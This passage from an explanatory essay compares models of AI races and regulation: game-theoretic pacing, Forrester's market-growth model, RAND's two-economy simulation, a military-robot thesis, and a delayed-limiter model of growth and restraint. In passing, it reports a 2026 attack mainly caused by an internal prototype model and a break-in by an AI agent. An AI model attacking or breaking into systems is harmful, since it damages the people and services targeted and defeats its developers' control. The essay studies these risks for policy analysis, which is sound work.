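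In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the danger comes from learning that a race is close. An evaluator might reduce both problems by confirming that a developer has kept to an agreed pace without publishing exactly how capable its models are. Gan models the opposite extreme, in which every developer publishes its findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead and all of them slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, open releases come late and leave out some of the research, and foreign rivals can use them too.

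The deployment-lag result also assumes that hidden models are harmless until release, but the model mainly responsible for the 2026 Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. If secret models can cause disasters, cheating is more dangerous for the developer that cheats, and an accident may reveal it. Developers that cared about these risks would be less tempted to cheat than the table suggests. But the agreement would also protect them less, since a rival's secret race could harm them before they knew about it.

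### Investors, debts and rerouting

The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no development costs, so a developer can pause for five years and resume without raising money or paying for an unused data centre. The game-theoretic models in this section either fix each developer's resources or leave money out, though simulations of AI races can include funding that grows with success.

Outside investors could make pacing harder. A developer that needs a new funding round every year has to survive until the next one, so it can't decide on long-run profits alone. If investors see a pause as falling behind, the developer may run out of money even when pacing would have been more profitable. OpenAI would be more exposed to this than Anthropic because it relies more on outside money. But investors who own shares in several developers lose less when a customer moves between them, and might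 prefer that all of them slow down.

Debt can make a developer more willing to risk disaster. Suppose it owes $100 billion a year for computing capacity and will go bankrupt unless its revenue keeps growing. Its shareholders would be left with nothing after either bankruptcy or a disaster. The closer it is to bankruptcy, the less an additional risk of disaster matters to them, and the more attractive racing becomes. A warning that would slow a developer with plenty of cash might therefore not slow one with large bills.

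Fudenberg and Koh's model also leaves out rerouting. In the model, a higher hazard never favours racing, because bad news about safety has no effect on profits until disaster strikes. But a break-in by an AI agent may also persuade customers and investors that the technology is more valuable. In the example where *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, developers do better by pacing together when the hazard is above 0.1. If an attack raises their estimate of the hazard from 0.08 to 0.12, they would now do better by pacing. But if the attack also makes capability more profitable, so that α − β rises to 0.26, the threshold becomes 0.13, and they would still do better by racing.

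## System-dynamics models of AI races

In most game-theoretic models, developers work out their best choice given what they expect rivals to do. System dynamics, a method for simulating stocks, flows and delays on a computer, instead assumes that people follow simple rules, such as ordering more chips when customers have to wait, and often act on old information. It suits the capital and safety loops well because it can represent accumulating money and delayed decisions.

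### How a company stalls its own growth

Jay Forrester invented system dynamics, using ideas from a field of engineering that had helped develop radar and aircraft simulators. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* reports that modellers applied it almost exclusively to company problems until the late 1960s. Forrester's 1968 market growth model came from his experience advising young technology companies around Boston, according to the textbook chapter *A Conceptual Model of Market Growth and Capital Investment*. Most new companies fail, many of the rest stagnate, and very few grow quickly for long.

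Forrester's model shows how a company can stagnate even when there are plenty of customers. Salespeople bring in orders, and the revenue pays for more salespeople, which is a reinforcing loop. If orders exceed what the factory can make, customers wait longer and some of them buy elsewhere, which is a balancing loop. Long waits also give managers a reason to expand the factory, but managers take time to notice the waits and believe they will last, and the new capacity takes time to build.

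Suppose a factory makes 100 machines a month and has 200 orders waiting, so customers wait two months. The sales force begins bringing in 120 orders a month. Five months later, 300 orders are waiting and the wait is three months. Enough customers give up that new orders fall back to 100 a month. The managers now see steady sales that the factory can just meet. In Forrester's model, they judge waits partly by what the company is used to, so three months gradually comes to seem normal. They see no reason to expand, and the company stops growing even though the market would have bought more.

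Anthropic was in a similar position in the spring of 2026, when Claude users ran into usage limits, but it could rent a finished data centre from SpaceX. A developer without that option might stall for a year or two because it hadn't placed an order early enough. If one of its models caused an incident during that time, outsiders could easily mistake the stall for a response to the incident.

### Two competing economies

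A shortage of hardware can also protect whoever is ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two rival economies after the arrival of AI that can replace human workers at every task, and examines when a temporary lead fades and when it keeps growing. Sytsma calls this a dynamic economic model, but it consists of stocks and feedback loops much like Forrester's.

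The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following country in AI quality, AI use, AI hardware, and other capital. Wide use provides experience that improves the AI, better AI spreads further, and the extra income pays for more hardware. This is similar to the capital loop, but with countries instead of companies. The follower can catch up by copying the leader, and neither country can run more AI than its hardware allows.

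When hardware is plentiful, the core of the model comes down to two equations (with simpler letters than Sytsma's):

growth of quality gap = *b* × usage gap − *f* × quality gap

growth of usage gap = *d* × quality gap − *u* × usage gap

Here *b* is how much use improves the AI, *d* is how much better AI increases use, and *f* and *u* are how fast each gap would close by itself. If *f* and *u* are positive, the lead grows when *b* × *d* is greater than *f* × *u*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *b* and *d* are 0.9 and *f* and *u* are 0.2. Either gap alone would halve in about three and a half years, but *b* × *d* is 0.81 and *f* × *u* is only 0.04, so each gap keeps the other growing. If AI improves itself quickly enough, *f* becomes negative, and the lead grows whatever the other values are.

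Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Sytsma based the range for the rate at which differences in use fade on how quickly people adopted smartphones, and the range for the hardware rate on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. There was no evidence for *b* and *d*, so each could take any value from 0 to 1.

The lead kept growing in about 79 per cent of runs. In half of runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start barely changed how often leads grew, but made them larger. When investment adjusted quickly, a hundredfold income gap appeared in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 per cent of runs with a two-year one.

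The 79 per cent mostly reflects the choice of ranges. AI quality could feed back on itself at anything from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, and five-eighths of that range is positive, which guarantees a growing lead. The upper limit rests on several guesses. AI software progress runs at about 1.4 a year (a doubling every six months), and Sytsma supposes that automated research would quadruple it, adding three times the present rate. Half of the addition counts towards quality, and a quarter of that stays with the leader:

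1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.525, rounded down to 0.5

These figures imply that a little under half of the runs without self-improving AI also ended in a growing lead. Random values from Sytsma's ranges would satisfy *b* × *d* > *f* × *u* about 86 per cent of the time, so scarce hardware probably stopped many leads from growing. Scarcity stops helping the follower once the leader earns enough to add hardware faster. Even so, runs without self-improving AI seldom produced enormous gaps, and accounted for only 82 of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap.

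Sytsma also tests two responses the follower could make once the leader's income is five times its own. *Denial* restricts the leader's access to chips and infrastructure, and *containment* keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each would have prevented within the 20 years.

| Follower's response | With self-improving AI | Without it |
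|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial is much less effective against self-improving AI because it mostly weakens the feedback loops that run through hardware and use, while quality keeps growing by itself. Acting before the gap reaches fivefold helps, but even then strong denial prevents only about a quarter of these cases. A safety signal that only made customers buy less AI might have the same weakness, since capability would keep growing if AI research could continue without their money.

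Sytsma's model leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control, so nothing in it can make the leader slow down out of caution. This makes the model more useful for studying the capital loop than the safety loop.

### Two armies and their robots

Fear of a rival can drive spending even when nobody expects a profit. *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a Delft University of Technology master's thesis published by the Dutch research institute TNO, simulates two fictitious nations that build military robots. Nation A is richer and starts ahead, while nation B is growing faster and accepts less human control over its robots.

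The main stocks in Wilmes's model are each nation's robots under development, robots in service, military staff and other forces. The model also tracks the robots' average level of autonomy and technical quality. Each nation estimates how many robots its rival has and how good they are, decides how far ahead it wants to be, and orders enough to get there. Each nation's ordering rule is a balancing loop that closes a gap, but together the rules form a reinforcing loop because each nation's orders lead its rival to order more.

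Wilmes based the sizes of the economies and armed forces on data about real countries. Many of the delays, biases and staffing needs are estimates, drawn partly from interviews with Dutch defence experts. A run counts as an arms race if either nation's defence spending, as a share of its economy, rises by more than 50 per cent within five years. About 40 per cent of the 5,000 simulated runs, each covering 30 years, met this definition. Nearly four-fifths of these races involved a rise in both nations.

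In Wilmes's model, races were more common when the nations reacted quickly to each other. Fast reactions help in the safety loop because they stop a danger from growing, but between rivals they make it grow, because each round of orders prompts the next one sooner. The nations in the model take between eight months and two years to change how far ahead they want to be. OpenAI reassigned staff and released a new model within about three weeks of Gemini 3's launch, although it must have started work on the model earlier. If Wilmes's result carries over to companies, AI developers are more prone to racing than the nations in her model.

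Wilmes then tested attempts to obstruct the rival and limits on autonomy. The limit was level 5 on a ten-level scale, at which a machine carries out its own suggestions only after a person approves them. The nation with the most robots at the end, weighted by effectiveness, wins.

| Measure | Runs with an arms race | Races won by nation A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% |
| Limit on autonomy from the start | 24% | 10% |
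| Limit from year 15 | 30% | 15% |
| Limit once either nation reaches level 5 | 32% | 10% |
| A blocks B's funding | 14% | 54% |
| A blocks B's funding, parts and skilled staff | 10% | 87% |

In these figures, the limits reduce the number of races by a fifth to two-fifths. But Wilmes is inconsistent, and elsewhere explains why the earliest limit leads to slightly more races than no limit. She attributes the remaining races to nations building more robots when they can't build better ones, which is plausible either way. Company safety policies might have a similar side effect, because they restrict how a developer trains its models but not how much computing power it uses.

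Blocking the rival's funding looks more effective partly because of how Wilmes defines a race. A nation without money can't increase its spending, so it can't be in a race. When both nations block each other, races disappear. Her model also assumes that these measures always succeed and cost nothing.

Nations in Wilmes's model choose how many robots to buy, but the civilian research that makes the robots more autonomous proceeds independently of their rivalry. The simulations therefore can't show whether a race would accelerate AI. In about two-thirds of the simulated races, a nation spends more than 46 per cent of its economy on defence, which no country could sustain. Wilmes argues that the conditions for a race are informative even if the spending figures are not. But the conditions that lead to unsustainable budgets in the model may not be the ones that would start a real race.

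### From public anger to regulation

In 2026, a team at AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, built a three-layer model of how harm from AI might lead governments to restrict its development. The bottom layer contains the technical and commercial forces behind AI, the middle layer contains present and expected harms, and the top layer contains the political response. Regulation from the top layer limits growth in the bottom layer, which closes the safety loop.

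In the model's main reinforcing loop, more capable AI attracts investment and helps to build better AI. It also gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, but the systems they have to control become more powerful. Present harms and a growing risk of losing control anger the public, which leads to regulation. Activists speed up this last step, and industry obstructs it.

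Opposition to a pause in AI development can also reinforce itself. As AI grows, the economy depends on it more and the industry has more money to lobby against a pause, so AI keeps growing. The loop's strength depends on how politicians think about AI. If competition with a rival country replaces safety as their main concern, they will want different rules. Voluntary promises can also make binding rules seem unnecessary, a risk that applies to September's White House accord.

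The team began with plain-English accounts of causes and effects, searched the literature for evidence for and against them, and then turned them into equations, which it did not fit to measured data. Most variables run from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer apply.

The model represents incidents as a steady average rate instead of as separate events, which could change the result a great deal. Suppose politicians act only after an incident of severity 5 or more. One incident of severity 10 in ten years would make them act, but a steady severity of 1 a year never would, although the average is the same.

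The team's main conclusion is that a warning is weakened and delayed at each step on its way to regulation, so anything that shortens the path or amplifies the warning is valuable. If a warning arrives at a third of its original strength, the public's or politicians' reaction has to be three times as strong as the warning they received to make up for the loss. The team adds that transparency laws could matter more than they seem to if they help governments respond faster to later incidents.

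### A small model of growth and restraint

The team also built a much smaller model, with one quantity that grows and another that restrains it. Call them capacity *C* and the limiter *L*:

growth of *C* = *a*(*C* − *L*)

growth of *L* = *k*(*C* − *L*)

Capacity could be the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the limiter the length of tasks that rules and safeguards can handle. The further capacity is ahead of the limiter, the faster both grow. If the limiter starts at zero, capacity initially grows at the rate *a*. With a doubling every four months, *a* is ln 2 divided by a third of a year, or about 2.08 per year.

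Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the growth of the gap between them:

growth of gap = (*a* − *k*) × gap

If *k* is greater than *a*, the gap shrinks and capacity levels off. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity grows linearly. If *k* is smaller, capacity grows exponentially and indefinitely. Starting conditions affect only how long this takes and how high capacity gets. If there is no limiter at the start, capacity levels off at *k*/(*k* − *a*) times its starting level, which is 2 times when *k* = 2*a* and 11 times when *k* = 1.1*a*.

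Restraint has to grow faster than the problem it responds to. A government that tightens its rules after every incident could still fall short if each tightening is too small.

### What a delay does

The small model has no delays, although in reality a harm can take anything from days to years to become a decision. The following extension isn't part of the team's work. Suppose the limiter responds to the gap as it was a time τ ago, and suppose neither capacity nor the limiter can fall. Writing *G* for the gap:

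growth of *G* = *a* × (*G* now) − *k* × (*G* a time τ ago)

Could the gap keep growing at some steady rate *r*? At that rate, the gap a time τ ago was e^(−*r*τ) times its present size, so *r* would have to satisfy:

*r* + *k*e^(−*r*τ) = *a*

The left side is never smaller than (1 + ln *k*τ)/τ. If that minimum is greater than *a*, no steady rate satisfies the equation, and the gap must close at some point. Growth then stops. When *a*τ is greater than 1, the condition for this is:

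*k*/*a* > e^(*a*τ − 1)/(*a*τ)

For shorter delays, *k* > *a* is still enough. With a four-month doubling time, *a*τ reaches 1 at a delay of 5.8 months.

| Delay, with a four-month doubling | Rise in capacity before the limiter responds | *k*/*a* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 months | 2.7 times | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 8 times | 1.4 |
| 18 months | 23 times | 2.7 |
| 24 months | 64 times | 5.7 |
| 36 months | 512 times | 30 |

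A delayed limiter has to be stronger because it responds to a past gap, which is smaller than the present one. A one-year delay requires less than an eightfold increase in strength, because the past and present gaps become closer in size once the limiter starts to slow growth. Doubling the delay to two years raises the required strength fourfold, to a ratio of 5.7. This ratio depends only on *a*τ, the growth rate times the delay, so a one-year delay would also require a ratio of 5.7 if the doubling time fell to two months.

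Growth may stop far too late even when the condition holds. This table is for the case where there is no limiter at the start and the limiter responds only to later gaps.

| *k*/*a* | Final capacity without a delay | Final capacity with a 12-month delay | Growth stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 times the start | No limit | Never |
| 2 | 2 times | 170 times | 42 months |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 41 times | 28 months |
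| 5 | 1.25 times | 20 times | 21 months |

If models could complete 12-hour tasks at the start, a limiter with *k* = 2*a* and no delay would stop task length from growing beyond 24 hours. With a one-year delay, task length would reach about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time human work. With that delay, task length would rise at least eightfold however strong the limiter was.

The companies' own responses in 2026 took well under 5.8 months. Even the 83 days OpenAI took to notify the Australian agency would have been short enough. For decisions inside a company, the main question is therefore whether the response is strong enough.

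This condition is much harder to meet with new laws. New York's RAISE Act took 22 months from introduction to effect, and if every response took that long, *k*/*a* would have to exceed 4.4. A law already in force can avoid most of that delay.

### When part of the signal brings in money

Warnings may also attract investors or persuade a government to spend more on AI, although the evidence for such rerouting is mixed. To include this, return to the small model without a delay. Suppose a share ρ of the signal goes to investors instead of regulators. It raises the growth rate of capacity by ρ*m*, where *m* is how strongly a fully rerouted signal would speed up growth, and it leaves the limiter with only the remaining share:

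growth of *C* = (*a* + ρ*m*)(*C* − *L*)

growth of *L* = *k*(1 − ρ)(*C* − *L*)

Growth stops only if the weakened limiter is still stronger than the faster growth, which requires:

ρ < (*k* − *a*)/(*k* + *m*)

If *k* = 2*a* and *m* = *a*, growth can be stopped only if less than a third of the signal is rerouted. If the rerouted share attracted no money (*m* = 0), the limit would be a half. Rerouting therefore weakens the restraint and also speeds up the growth it has to stop.

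With the same values, capacity ends at twice its starting level if none of the signal is rerouted, 4 times if 20% is, and 14 times if 30% is. Even a modest effect on investment can therefore undo most of what regulators achieve.

The two extensions also reinforce each other. With a four-month doubling time and a one-year delay in the limiter, the share that can be rerouted falls from a third to about 11 per cent. Regulators may have more time than this figure suggests, because it assumes that rerouted money speeds up growth at once, while new data centres take a year or two to build.

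Several features of these results come from the equations and might not hold for real AI development:

- Once growth stops, it never restarts, because the limiter can't fall. Real restraints do weaken. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, for example, and the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties. If capacity and the limiter could both fall, a long delay would make them swing up and down, as the water temperature does in the long-pipe shower.
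- Every response arrives after exactly the same delay, while real ones range from a quick decision at a developer to years of legislation.
- Capacity and the limiter share a scale, but nobody knows how much regulation matches a given amount of capability. The choice of scale matters as well, since METR's time horizons have a doubling time and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index don't.
- Growth needs no outside support, although most of the rough estimates of the capital loop's gain were too low for that loop to keep growing by itself.

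### Numbers for things nobody has measured

Critics of system dynamics object that a precise number makes a poorly understood idea look settled. Public anger about AI, for example, has no natural unit, but a modeller has to give it a value, which the computer turns into a smooth curve. A reader who sees only the curve can't tell which inputs are measurements and which are guesses.

The Safety Camp team replies that writing their assumptions as equations made them examine some for the first time, and that the list of things they knew they didn't know kept growing. They regard the causal diagram as their main result and use the simulations mostly to check that it is consistent. They also invite users to question the model's values and which loops and connections belong in it.

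That is a good defence of modelling as a way to learn, but it does less to protect people who see only the results. The team also revised the model when an outcome seemed implausible. This can catch mistakes, but it can also remove surprising results that are true. So if the finished model matches what its builders expected, that is weak evidence that they were right.

The team has not yet done a *sensitivity analysis*, which means varying the inputs systematically to see which conclusions hold, because it lacked the time and suitable tools. Its view that the speed and openness of the response to incidents are among the most powerful levers therefore remains a judgement. Such an analysis can matter a great deal. In the extended small model with a one-year delay, for example, raising *k* from 2*a* to 3*a* cuts the final capacity from 170 times the starting level to 41 times, and nobody knows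 the real value of *k* well enough to choose between the two.

Sytsma and Wilmes each varied their inputs across thousands of runs, drawing values evenly from each range, so an extreme value was as likely as a moderate one. The share of runs with a given outcome is therefore not its probability, and the 40 per cent in the thesis doesn't mean that two such nations would have a 40 per cent chance of an arms race. If the RAND range for self-improvement ended at 0.10 instead of 0.50, the share of runs with a growing lead would fall from 79 to about 58 per cent, without any new evidence about AI.

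No one has *calibrated* any of the three models against a real AI race, which would mean choosing values that reproduce past events and then checking the model against later ones. A modeller could fit a model to data up to the end of 2025 and check whether it predicted the pauses and fundraising of 2026. For the small model, the modeller could estimate *a* from METR's time horizons and τ from the dates of incidents and decisions. The remaining values, *k*, ρ and *m*, depend on how much developers would have trained without the warnings, and no developer has published the records of computing power needed to estimate this.
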